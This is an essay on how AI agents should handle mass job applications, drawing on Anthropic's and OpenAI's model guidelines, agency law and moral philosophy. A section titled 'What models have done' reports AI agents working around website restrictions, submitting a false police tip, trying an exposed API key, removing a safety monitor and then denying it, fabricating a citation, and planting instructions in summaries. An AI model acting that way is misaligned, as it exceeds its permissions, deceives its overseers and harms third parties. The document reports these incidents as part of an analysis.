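Claude should treat anything it reads while working, including a job advertisement, as information, not as a command. If an advertisement forbids AI-written letters, Claude doesn't have to obey the ban, but should consider it when deciding how to carry out the accountant's instructions. She presumably doesn't want to be disqualified, so Claude should at least tell her about the ban.

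### A letter she signs and a form the agent submits

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie about liking a gift, and it shouldn't give users a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If this standard applied to cover letters, an agent would have to be careful even with ordinary tailoring, which works largely by choosing what to emphasise.

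But the honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, both sides know the essay doesn't express Claude's opinion, so Claude isn't lying. A letter that the accountant signs is similar, because she is making the claims to the employer.

That doesn't make fabrication acceptable, because the rules on avoiding harm apply instead when Claude helps someone else make a statement. A flat ban on writing anything false would rule out good uses, such as writing a fraudster's CV for a novelist or a batch of fake CVs for a recruiter to test her screening software, so this division makes sense.

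Under the harm rules, Claude should consider how the text will affect people. If the accountant isn't chartered and asks her agent to say she is, the claim could harm both the employer and honest rivals. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive documents or help people who are trying to deceive, so Claude should leave the qualification out. It can still write the rest of the letter, as long as it tells her it hasn't done everything she asked.

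This is a matter of judgement, not one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, which cover things like mass-casualty weapons and attacks on power grids. It also depends on what the agent knows, and Claude usually can't check whether the accountant is chartered. If she lies to Claude, Askell and colleagues place at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm on her.

Submitting a form is less straightforward than drafting a letter. If the agent enters "six" under years of experience, the employer will understand this as the accountant's claim. But the form may also have a box that reads "I completed this application without using AI". That statement is formally hers, but the agent would be ticking the box after doing the work that makes the statement false.

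The constitution's sections on helpfulness, honesty and harm don't mention job applications, so they don't settle whether ticking the box is Claude's assertion or the accountant's. That hardly matters here, because if the assertion is Claude's, it is a lie, and if it is the accountant's, Claude is taking a deceptive action on her behalf. The agent should leave the box unticked and tell her why, even if it then can't submit the form.

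If a recruiter replies to the application and asks whether she is talking to a person, Claude's answer would clearly be its own statement rather than the accountant's. Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, so it shouldn't pretend to be the accountant.

### Building codes and unrequested changes

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. For example, the contractor can build an extension that the neighbours find ugly but can't leave out the fire protection.

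There is something like a safety code against fabrication. Employers generally treat an invented qualification as grounds for dismissal, and in some places it can be fraud. No such code limits how many truthful applications a person may send, apart from particular rules like the NIH's limit of six a year, so the comparison allows the accountant's order for 300 letters. But it doesn't show that the order is harmless, since lawmakers often write safety codes only after something has gone wrong.

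Anthropic also judges Claude more strictly for things nobody asked it to do. A financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. Anthropic generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to cause with its help. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a class to a future burglar.

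Suppose the accountant tells her agent to write that she "led the audit" when she only helped with it. The agent shouldn't write this if it knows the truth, but most of the blame is hers. If she asks only for a stronger CV and the agent makes the change itself, it is in the position of the first adviser. She may not notice the change before the agent submits the application. The claim in the Freelancer.com letter that a method worked on the demonstration site may have been added this way.

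Anthropic lists several things that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. The table applies five of them to the accountant.

| Consideration | Truthful letters to 300 employers | An invented qualification |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | Some cost in reading time is nearly certain | It depends partly on whether the employer checks |
| How severe is it? | A few minutes for each employer | Possibly a bad hire and a lost job for a rival |
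| How many people does it affect? | Very many, if most applicants do the same | Usually one employer and its other applicants |
| How much difference does the model make? | Little, if another tool would write the letters | Little for a lie she could type herself, more for convincing details to support it |
| Did those affected consent? | Employers invited applications, but not this many | No |

Claude also has to weigh the benefits of helping, including the work's economic value to the accountant. Anthropic doesn't regard refusal as automatically safe, and it criticises both unrequested moral lectures and refusals based on unlikely harms. These considerations make it easy to justify writing one person's truthful letters, but not inventing her qualification.

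Under Anthropic's rules, Claude also shouldn't give deliberately weaker help while implying that it is doing its best. That rules out secretly making an applicant's letter duller so that employers can still tell which applicants made an effort. If Claude holds back, it has to tell the accountant, who can then decide whether to use another tool.

### A thousand accountants

Askell and colleagues write that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it similar requests. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them.

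Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 users might want to hurt someone, but most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

Imagining 1,000 people sending the same request is useful when the request is ambiguous, such as "make my CV match this advertisement". Suppose 950 of them want their real experience presented better, and 50 would be happy with invented experience. A model that invents experience to fill gaps would put false claims into the CVs of 950 people who never wanted them and may have to answer for them in an interview, whereas a model that keeps to the facts would disappoint only the other 50.

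The exercise is less helpful for truthful mass tailoring than for the chemicals example, where the danger comes from a few malicious users. With tailoring, all 1,000 users may be honest, and the harm comes from how many there are. Reading their 300,000 applications would take recruiters 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

Askell and colleagues give Claude a reason to consider everyone who makes the same request, but they don't explain how to count a harm that is noticeable only when many users contribute to it. They come closer when they discuss Claude's effect on public debate. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society more than one person doing the same, and Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of making people's views more alike. Applying this to cover letters would extend it considerably, and whether policy-level reasoning is sound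 there is a separate question.

Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and doesn't publish widely, so Claude could have guidance on job applications that outsiders haven't seen.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) introduced the current version, which is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.

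OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command", which Mowshowitz found essentially unchanged. Instructions at the "root" level come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and the model can set them aside if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else.

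Under the 2025 version, the model should do what users and developers ask unless the request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI wanted as few root-level rules as possible and used them mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. The accountant's 300 truthful letters fall into none of these categories, so the model should write them.

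An invented qualification is a harder case under these rules than under Anthropic's. The rule against breaking the law applies if the invention would be fraud, but many lies in applications are legal, such as an applicant telling 300 employers that each is her first choice. The values in the new version give the model more reason to object. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms. Employers accept applicants presenting themselves favourably, but not inventing experience.

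According to Newsroom America, honesty in the new version means that the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Like Anthropic's rules, this description concerns the model's own honesty more than the user's. A model may also argue for one side when a user explicitly asks it to, and a user who asks for a cover letter is plainly asking it to argue for the applicant.

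The new values don't settle what to do about volume. OpenAI's summary of its values doesn't specify whether a model should consider the foreseeable consequences of sending one more truthful letter, which takes two minutes of a recruiter's time, or of writing such letters for everyone, which leads employers to stop learning much from them. Norms don't help much either, because people haven't had time to develop any about how many applications an agent may send. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

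The Spec gives more guidance on what an agent may do during a task. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. Under the first, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant working under a contract. If the accountant ordered 300 applications, her agent shouldn't send 340 because it found more good openings, and it shouldn't name a salary or give out her referees' phone numbers without her agreement.

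The second principle is to control side effects. An agent should cause as little disruption as possible, prefer actions it can reverse, and disclose those it can't. Submitting an application is hard to reverse because the employer may already have read it by the time the accountant withdraws it, so the principle supports showing her the applications before sending them. The principle may not protect employers' time, since getting an employer to read the application is the purpose of the task, not a side effect.

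In October 2026, OpenAI expanded this guidance but moved it from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

Under the new version of OpenAI's guidance, a model shouldn't treat a prediction of what someone would want on reflection as a decision that person has already made. If 300 applications seem like a bad idea, the agent could tell the accountant that many of the jobs are poor matches and suggest a shorter list. If she still wants all 300 sent, the agent should send them.

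### Job platforms and Anthropic's own vacancies

An agent that submits applications is also subject to the rules of the site it uses. LinkedIn's user agreement has long forbidden members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods. Authorisation matters more than automation itself, since some sites provide automated tools. Freelancer.com, for example, sold its members a tool that wrote bids with one click.

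If LinkedIn catches an unauthorised agent, the accountant could lose access to her account in the middle of her search. An agent that served only her would therefore have reason to warn her about the ban. Being faithful to her intent, in OpenAI's terms, means getting her a job, and she can't get one through a site that has locked her out. This reason weakens if the site rarely catches anyone, whereas respect for the site's rules wouldn't depend on the risk of getting caught.

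Anthropic, which sells an AI writing tool, has faced the problem as an employer too. In early 2025, it asked job applicants not to use AI assistants when applying. It wanted to keep using letters, written without AI, as a signal of their interest in the company and of how well they communicated.

In July 2025, Anthropic changed the rule to let applicants use Claude to improve a CV or cover letter, but asked them to write the first draft themselves. Like the Judicial Appointments Commission's rule, the new rule would not allow the accountant's agent to write her letter from scratch.

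Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid causing Anthropic legal or reputational harm through its own conduct, but otherwise not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help users. When someone applies for a job at Anthropic, Claude should therefore give the company the same consideration as any other employer. An agent that told applicants about Anthropic's hiring rule but not about other employers' rules would be giving Anthropic special treatment.

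### What models have done

Models sometimes break these rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

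In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model filled in a web form, as an applicant's agent would, and sent false information to an organisation outside the conversation. A similar error on a recruitment site could leave an employer with a false application, possibly in a real person's name. The habit of working around restrictions is also worrying, because job sites that ban bots try to block them. An agent that got past the block would break the site's terms on the accountant's behalf, perhaps without her knowledge.

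Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, Mowshowitz reports, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. This rule addresses one way such accidents can happen. The Spec also forbids models to get around a prohibition by delegating the action or doing it indirectly.

OpenAI's models have misbehaved too. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that in September 2026 the company disclosed six kinds of incident from the previous six months. In one case a model made up a citation, and in another a model found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and tried to use it. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed another case in October, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

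The made-up citation is the closest parallel to fabrication in an application. A citation supports a claim much as a qualification supports a CV, so a model that invents a citation when it has no real source might also invent a qualification when an applicant lacks one.

Another of OpenAI's incidents suggests how errors could spread through a long series of applications. During long tasks, a model often summarises its work so that a later copy can continue. Pearl reports that in 27 cases during training, an unreleased model wrote summaries that in effect planted instructions for its successor. An agent sending 300 applications might also rely on summaries. If one of them changed "helped with the audit" to "led the audit", every later letter could repeat the claim, even if no later copy intended to deceive anyone. This would be less likely if the agent went back to the original CV for each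 letter.

These incidents don't show how often models misbehave. Companies can only disclose what they notice, and a handful of cases among a vast number of tasks could mean a very low rate. Some of the incidents happened in training, testing or internal use rather than ordinary work, so they can't be used to estimate the risk to someone who uses an agent to apply for jobs.

Systematic tests would be better evidence. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests for measuring how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. But a model's overall score could hide poor behaviour in a narrow area like job applications. There is little direct evidence on what current models do when an applicant asks them to embellish or invent a credential.

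A developer could collect that evidence by repeating the Port Authority's trick, giving a model a true CV and a job advertisement that requires experience with a nonexistent part. In one version, the user would ask for a truthful letter, which would show how often the model invents experience unprompted. In another, the user would ask for a specific false claim, which would show how often the model agrees to lie. In a third, the user would ask for a letter that meets every requirement. This version is probably the most realistic, since an applicant may not realise that meeting every requirement would take a false claim.

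## Arguments for and against an agent holding back

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules give an agent good reason not to invent a qualification. They don't settle whether it should write fewer truthful applications because of the combined effect of everyone's applications on the signals employers rely on. An agent could hold back by declining to tailor, by tailoring only for the employers an applicant most wants, or by sending 40 applications when she asked for 300, but in each case it would have to tell her.

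### Loyalty to the applicant

One defence of full service treats the agent like a lawyer or a career coach:

1. An agent should follow its principal's lawful instructions and act for her benefit.
2. The accountant has asked for 300 true, tailored letters. Her request is lawful, and the letters improve her chances.
3. The agent should therefore write all 300 as well as it can.

A career coach who thought too many applicants had polished letters wouldn't write a duller one for her own client. The accountant is also unlikely to read all 300 letters, so she has to trust the agent to act in her interest.

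*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how a well-meaning agent could betray that trust. An AI agent asked to buy a phonograph for under $500 finds two sellers of the same model and chooses the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to value in training. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An AI agent that cut the accountant's list to 40 to help employers sort candidates would be doing something similar, but with her career at stake rather than a few dollars.

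But an agent's duty of loyalty doesn't extend to wronging other people for the principal. The American Law Institute requires agents to follow only lawful instructions, and Riedl and Desai also make an exception to loyalty for acts that break the law. Saylor Academy's *Agent's Personal Liability* explains that an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong, such as fraud) is liable even if the principal ordered it. Software can't pay damages, but an applicant's instructions don't excuse inventing a qualification, whether the agent is software or a person.

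Agency law also allows open restraint, because an agent may do something otherwise disloyal if the principal knows the facts that matter to her decision and agrees. If a service told the accountant before she signed up that it sends at most 40 applications a month, she could accept the limit or go elsewhere, a choice the phonograph buyer did not have. The argument from loyalty therefore rules out secret rationing but not a limit that applicants know about.

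The same rule on consent could cover a model that writes for rival candidates. An applicant can agree in advance to a type of conduct she should expect in the ordinary course of the service, and most people would expect a popular service to have other customers. The service would still need further consent to use one candidate's confidential salary demands to help another. An agent also must not deal with its principal on behalf of the other side, and a company could break this rule if its model writes the accountant's application and then scores it for the employer.

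How well the legal comparison fits depends on what the agent does. DeMott (2007) explains in *Disloyal Agents* that a common-law agent can affect the principal's legal relations, for example by creating obligations for her. Architects and garage mechanics work for their clients without being agents in this sense. Software that drafts a letter for the accountant to send is more like the architect, while software that submits a binding tender for a firm is more like a legal agent. A courtroom lawyer is a poor comparison for either, because in court the other side usually has a lawyer too and a judge decides between them, whereas employers have to do the judging themselves.

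### Authority, rivals and automated employers

Another argument for full service is that nobody has given AI agents the authority to ration help. An agent that limits applications takes opportunities from some people to benefit others, and it knows little about the job market it would be managing. It should therefore leave any limits to employers, job platforms and lawmakers, who can consult the people affected and correct their own mistakes.

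One objection is that a model can't avoid affecting who gets hired, because writing every letter also shifts opportunities between people. For example, when letters stop being a useful signal, strong applicants lose and weak ones gain. But the model's lack of knowledge is still a serious problem, because AI help can make screening more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others, and a model can't tell from one conversation which effect its letter will have. An agent that rationed help by guesswork might turn away the applicants whose letters would have been most informative to employers. This argument against holding back is much weaker when a developer has studied the limit, published it and applied it to everyone.

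Applicants can also argue that if other accountants tailor their letters, an accountant who doesn't will lose out without making letters informative again. Nobody has to accept a substantial loss that does no good, so her agent shouldn't impose one on her.

The philosopher Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, answers a similar defence from businesses. Athletes whose rivals take steroids must either take them or lose. Heath accepts that such pressure can excuse wrongdoing, but argues that it never justifies it. This is a good answer to an applicant who invents experience because "everyone exaggerates". It doesn't answer the accountant, because it applies to truthful tailoring only if such tailoring is wrong.

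Pressure also excuses some parties more than others. An applicant who has rent to pay may have a decent excuse for exaggerating, but her agent has no such need. A developer whose competitors let their models fabricate is under commercial pressure to do the same, but it has far more freedom to refuse than the applicant does.

A last defence is that employers automate too. A company whose software rejects people in seconds, or that advertises jobs it has no plans to fill, can hardly insist that applicants spend an hour on each letter. This argument has some force, because an extra application takes little of a recruiter's time if software does the first sort. But a small charity whose director reads every letter hasn't automated anything, and its interests still matter whatever other employers do. Automation also doesn't justify lying to the employers who use it, since a person may still hire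 someone because of the lie.

### Winning in ways that defeat the point of competing

The best-developed case for restraint comes from Heath's account of why society allows competition even though competitors make life harder for one another. If one runner trains for three hours a day, a less talented rival may train for four, and the first then has to match him. When everyone trains equally, the most talented runner still wins, but all of them are more tired. Society encourages this because other people benefit, in this case the spectators.

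Steroids create the same pressure on rivals but damage the athletes' health. Heath thinks the rules of a competition should separate methods that benefit outsiders from those that don't, and that competitors should respect the purpose of the rules where there are gaps. In one of his examples, paprika makers in Hungary in 1994 improved the colour of their spice by adding old paint, much of it containing lead. Buyers couldn't tell, and honest makers came under pressure to do the same. Officials had to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

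Applied to hiring, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competition for jobs is acceptable, despite the harm to those who lose, because it helps put people in jobs that suit them.
2. Competitors shouldn't win by methods that defeat this purpose, even legal ones.
3. Mass tailoring by agents makes it harder for employers to identify suitable people and uses up their time.
4. Applicants and their agents should therefore hold back from it.

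Applbaum (1999), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, supports the argument by denying that a professional role makes harmful acts acceptable. He examines defences based on the rules of the game, consent and good overall outcomes, among others, and concludes that roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions". In an example of Applbaum's that Heath reports, a used-car buyer fully expects the dealer to lie about the car's defects, but the dealer still has no right to lie. Similarly, employers may expect some exaggeration in CVs, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

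This is a strong argument against fabrication, which exploits what employers can't see, just as the paprika makers exploited what buyers couldn't see. It also applies to some true statements. Heath criticises food companies for labelling a product "now fat free" when it never contained fat. An agent would do much the same if it wrote that the accountant's audits "now meet legal standards", implying an improvement when they had always met them.

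Ordinary truthful tailoring is different, because it gives an employer relevant information about the accountant that a generic CV might obscure. It also doesn't need the agent's role to justify it, since a friend could write her a good, true letter without wronging anyone. Applbaum argues that a role doesn't excuse acts that would be wrong outside it, so his argument doesn't count against this kind of tailoring.

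Heath's argument applies better to the number of applications. He objects when firms profit by shifting burdens onto others, and he counts congestion as one of those burdens. The accountant's 300 applications take up ten hours of other people's time, and she doesn't compensate them for it.

Heath wrote about managers, so his rules may not apply to job applicants. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* argues that his approach must extend beyond managers, because markets wouldn't tend towards efficient results if everyone else exploited market failures. If so, the rules would also apply to applicants. They apply to a firm that writes tenders in either case.

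A more serious objection is that real hiring is far from ideal. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, raises this problem for Heath's theory in general. Heath himself cites a theorem in economics showing that, once a market falls short of perfect competition in one respect, bringing it closer in another may not make it more efficient. If an employer's software favours fluent writers over good accountants, an accountant who writes a plain letter on principle removes herself from the competition and helps a fluent but weaker candidate. Heath also admits that competition would probably prevent any company from following all his rules in the near term.

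### Free-riding on other people's effort

A letter may persuade employers partly because other applicants still put effort into theirs. An agent's letter benefits from the reputation of those letters without adding to it. If it is unfair to benefit from a practice while leaving the work to others, the accountant is treating careful letter-writers unfairly.

Most people who wrote letters by hand, however, did it to get a job, not to maintain a shared practice that anyone had agreed to. Writing them was also always harder for some applicants than for others.

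Heath's example of a useful moral rule is not leaving newspapers on the subway. Each rider would like to leave his own behind, but all prefer clean trains, so everyone gains if everyone follows the rule. A rule that applicants must write their own letters doesn't benefit everyone, because weak applicants do better when letters stop revealing their weakness. Careful letter-writers can reasonably regret how agents affect them, but they can't show that everyone would gain if applicants went back to writing their own letters.

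The argument for holding back is much stronger when an employer has asked all applicants to write without AI. Those who comply give up an advantage under a rule that also binds their rivals, and a rival who secretly uses an agent benefits from their honesty.

### Does one application make a difference?

Even if mass tailoring does harm, the accountant can reply that her own applications don't. Hardly any employer will change how it hires because of her letter, and if letters become worthless, that would have happened without her.

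In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) replies to this kind of argument with the case of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a one-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average, her purchase causes one extra chicken to be raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered one for each sale.

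Hiring could work in the same way. Suppose an employer will stop considering letters once it has received 1,000 from agents, and that this would cost the employer and strong applicants $30,000 in total. Each letter is worth $20 to the person who sends it. If *b* is that benefit, *B* the total harm and *n* the number of letters that triggers it, then

expected value of one letter = *b* − *B*/*n* = $20 − $30,000/1,000 = −$10.

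Each letter would then do more harm than good on average, though 999 of the 1,000 senders cause no harm at all.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that people usually know more than Kagan's calculation assumes. He imagines a seller who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that her purchase won't be the 18,001st, so its expected effect on production is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that shops throw away or sell for dog food.

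Employers have buffers too. A company that reviews its hiring process every few years won't react to one more letter, and an applicant who knows that the company has received only 300 letters from agents can ignore the risk of sending the thousandth. But knowing more can increase the expected harm. If she knows that the count is between 990 and 999, with each number equally likely, her letter has a one-in-ten chance of triggering the change, and the expected harm is $3,000.

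Some harms may occur without any single act triggering them. Kagan adapts a case from Derek Parfit, in which 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. A single switch increases the current too little for the victim to notice, but all 1,000 together cause terrible pain. Trust in letters might decline like this, with each agent-written letter making employers very slightly more sceptical.

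Parfit thought that harms too small to notice could still count morally. He rejected the simpler idea of dividing the total harm equally among everyone involved. If five people save 25 lives that four could have saved, each would count as saving five under equal division. The fifth person could then claim to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one other person who would otherwise die.

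Kagan denies that a large harm can consist entirely of steps that make no difference. Suppose a victim's pain is caused by many switches, turned on one at a time. Asked whether they are in pain, the victim answers "no" with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on, so the answer must change at some point. In hiring, this would mean that some tailored letter eventually changes an employer's decision, even if nobody knows which one.

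The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011, and Budolfson credits her with important objections to the idea that every such case has a threshold. *What Is the Point of Helping?* goes further and calls Kagan's approach untenable for the reasons she gives. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky later distinguishes an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, from a chance of making only a tiny difference. She doubts that expected value solves the problem in either case.

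Nefsky leaves room for individuals to have a reason to act. On her view, as Walsh describes it, a person's contribution can make no difference alone and still not be superfluous. In Parfit's example, a group of people each give a little water to be shared among many wounded men. One person's water relieves nobody noticeably, but the men get relief only because people give. An accountant who writes her own letters might similarly help keep letters worth reading, as long as enough others do it too. Walsh accepts that such contributions are possible but doesn't think they create an individual duty, and argues that the responsibility belongs to the group.

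This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, but it suggests that the accountant has at most a weak duty to protect the information in letters. The chance that she affects it is usually tiny, she may lose a lot by abstaining, and AI sometimes makes letters more informative. This reasoning doesn't extend to the time recruiters spend on her applications, which doesn't depend on any threshold. If an employer reads only the first 50 applications, hers may also take the place of someone else's.

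The no-difference argument does not justify lying either. Budolfson limits his objection to acts that violate nobody's rights, and notes that joining a group assault is wrong even if the victim would have suffered just as much otherwise. A false claim wrongs the employer who relies on it, no matter how many other people are lying.

People who don't have to change their own behaviour may still have to support a collective solution. Freiman (2023) quotes Budolfson's earlier view that individuals don't have to reduce their emissions but do have to favour effective climate policy. The accountant could likewise use an agent while supporting a fair cap on everyone's applications. Heath says that businesses shouldn't oppose rules that correct market failures. By that standard, a company that sells application agents would be more at fault for lobbying against such a cap than the accountant would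 be for using its product.

### When one model serves millions

The no-difference argument fails for a developer that sets the behaviour of a widely used model. One customer is very unlikely to change how many T-shirts Richard prints. A wholesaler who adds an order for 5,000 is certain to change it, because the order brings sales to 19,000 even in Richard's slowest month. A developer whose model writes a large share of the market's applications is in the wholesaler's position, so the small effect of each letter doesn't excuse it.

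It is less clear how a model should take this into account when it answers one person. The argument for treating each answer as a policy for all similar requests is that copies of a model tend to respond to such requests alike, so the model can't sensibly treat its answer to the accountant as an exception.

But the copy that answers her doesn't control the others. If it refused because of a chance difference in its reasoning, the others would still write letters, and she would lose out without protecting anything. The developer does choose for everyone, because training affects all the copies. The developer can also find out how many applications its models write and in which industries, while a model in one conversation usually can't.

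Letting each copy of the model set its own limit could also treat similar applicants differently. One accountant might get 300 letters and another 40 because they phrased their requests differently. Policy-level reasoning therefore supports having the developer set and publish a limit more strongly than it supports having the model improvise one. The model can still use this reasoning for choices that don't require market data, such as refusing to fill gaps in CVs with invented experience.

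Even a developer may object that restraint achieves nothing because users will switch:

1. Holding back is worthwhile only if it preserves information or saves readers' time.
2. Users who can't get 300 letters from one model will get them from another.
3. Holding back therefore inconveniences users and achieves nothing.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people would switch to rival tools. Suppose strong applicants write their own letters, 80% of weak applicants use agents, and half of those agents run on one model. In the earlier worked example, the average worth of an applicant who sends a tailored letter is about 73.3 under these assumptions. If that model's developer withdrew its help and nobody switched, the figure would rise to 82.9. If nine in ten switched, it would rise only to 74.1. Since rival tools cost as little as $20, most determined users probably would switch.

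*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) accepts that cooperating is pointless when everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway. It finds the real difficulty in cases where each party acts rightly by its own theory but together they produce a bad result. Three large developers could be in this position. Each could be correct that its customers would go to the other two if it refused to write the letters, so all three write them, even though a common limit would have kept letters informative.

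Developers would find it hard to arrange a common limit themselves. Heath notes that antitrust law widely prohibits competitors from agreeing not to compete, and an agreement to write fewer applications might break that law. Limits set by job platforms don't have this problem, and applicants can't escape them by changing tools.

A careful agent that refuses to write truthful letters in bulk could also make things worse, because some of its users may switch to a tool that invents experience. Employers would then get just as many applications, with more lies in them. This is a good reason to keep helping with truthful tailoring.

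An agent can't justify fabricating by saying that the applicant could get the same help elsewhere, just as a hired liar can't defend himself by saying that his client would have found another liar. Similarly, Askell and colleagues don't think it would fit Claude's character to provide, without hesitation, detailed instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. If truthful letters are wrong, it is only because of their combined effects, so the case against writing them is weaker when refusing wouldn't change those effects.

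### What employers and rivals can demand

Employers have no right to informative cover letters, even though they lose something when letters stop being informative. Letters were informative because they were hard to write, and nobody promised to keep them hard. An employer who once judged applicants' neatness by their handwriting had no grounds to complain about people who bought typewriters. Employers can also change what they ask for, which individual applicants can't do. Their loss still counts as a harm when a developer weighs harms against benefits.

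Employers have a right not to be deceived. When AI use was rare, a letter written by an agent could mislead them even if everything in it was true, because they might take it as a sign of hours of effort. Recruiters now assume that many applicants use AI, so a good letter no longer implies that effort.

This differs from the excuse that Applbaum denies the car dealer, who makes a false statement and hopes the buyer's low expectations will excuse it. The accountant makes no claim in her letter about who wrote it. If the employer asks and she says she wrote it alone, she is lying, however common such lies are.

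Rival applicants have no right to stay ahead of an applicant whose agent tailors her letters. If they could demand that she write worse letters, she could demand the same of them. Losing to someone who described her real experience better is an ordinary risk of competing, though it can be a serious loss for a strong candidate who used to stand out. Rivals can fairly complain if she wins by inventing experience or by breaking a rule they followed.

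Employers can create such a rule by stating it. The argument for obeying a ban on AI is simple:

1. An employer may decide what kind of application it will consider, within the law.
2. An applicant who applies under those conditions lets the employer, and rivals who comply, believe that she has met them.
3. If she secretly breaks them, she deceives the employer and takes unfair advantage of those rivals.
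4. Her agent shouldn't help her do that.

An agent that follows an employer's ban on AI still works for the applicant. It can explain the rule, give whatever help the rule allows, or move on to the next vacancy. It also has no reason to apply one employer's ban to the other 299, since an employer that says nothing about AI hasn't asked applicants to limit their use of it.

This argument still applies when many applicants cheat, though less strongly. More than half of the applicants to one master's programme appear to have broken its ban, so those who obeyed may have put themselves at a disadvantage. In Heath's terms, that disadvantage could excuse a desperate applicant for cheating, but it wouldn't justify the agent in doing so. The applicants who obeyed have the strongest complaint about the cheating.

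A ban on applicants using AI can be unfair. An employer that imposes one while using AI to reject applicants can be accused of hypocrisy, and a ban that kept a disabled applicant from using the software she needs to write might be illegal. She has good reason to ask for an exception, complain, or apply openly with the software's help. But an unfair rule rarely justifies lying about having followed it, at least when the applicant could realistically ask for an exception.

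Agents also have to interpret badly written rules. Heath calls it gaming when competitors exploit a loophole that the rule's writers never intended. If an employer forbids "ChatGPT", an agent that runs on Claude would be gaming the rule by writing the applicant's letter anyway. If the employer asks for the applicant's "own work", it probably doesn't object to a spelling check, but it may object to an outline written by the agent, so the agent can suggest that the applicant ask the employer.

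Disclosure would help employers decide which agents' applications to accept. Riedl and Desai give the example of restaurants where bots book tables and resell them. A restaurant may want to block those bots but still accept a booking from an AI agent that represents a real customer, which it can do only if agents disclose whom they represent. Similarly, an employer might reject bulk applications from unidentified software but welcome one from an agent that names the accountant and confirms that she wants the job. For now, though, she may hesitate to disclose that an agent wrote her application, because some readers mark down applicants they suspect of using AI.

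### After a signal has collapsed

Several reasons for holding back apply only if employers still learn something from letters. Kagan imagines an all-knowing caller who assures a shopper that her purchase won't affect how many chickens suffer. He accepts that a theory concerned only with consequences then gives no reason to object to the purchase. Similarly, if an employer already learns nothing from letters, another tailored letter can't make them less informative.

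| Reason for holding back | While letters are informative | After they stop being informative |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving information | Weak for one applicant, stronger for a developer | None, unless restraint could restore the signal |
| Not free-riding on careful writers | Some | None, unless a rule still makes rivals write unaided |
| Saving readers' time | Some | The same, if anyone still reads the letters |
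| Not deceiving the employer | Strong | Strong |
| Obeying a stated ban | Strong | Strong, because some rivals still obey it |

An agent's restraint probably wouldn't restore a signal by itself. Employers who ignore cover letters won't notice that the letters have become more revealing. Even a developer with half the market for application tools would have to persuade employers to start reading letters again, and other tools could weaken the signal again in the meantime.

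But few markets have reached this point. On Freelancer.com, tailoring was still linked to callbacks after the platform launched its AI tool, though only about half as strongly as before. Letters may also matter more to a small charity than to a bank with 5,000 applicants. A developer therefore can't assume that the damage is complete and its own choices no longer matter, and an agent can't assume that a particular employer ignores letters.

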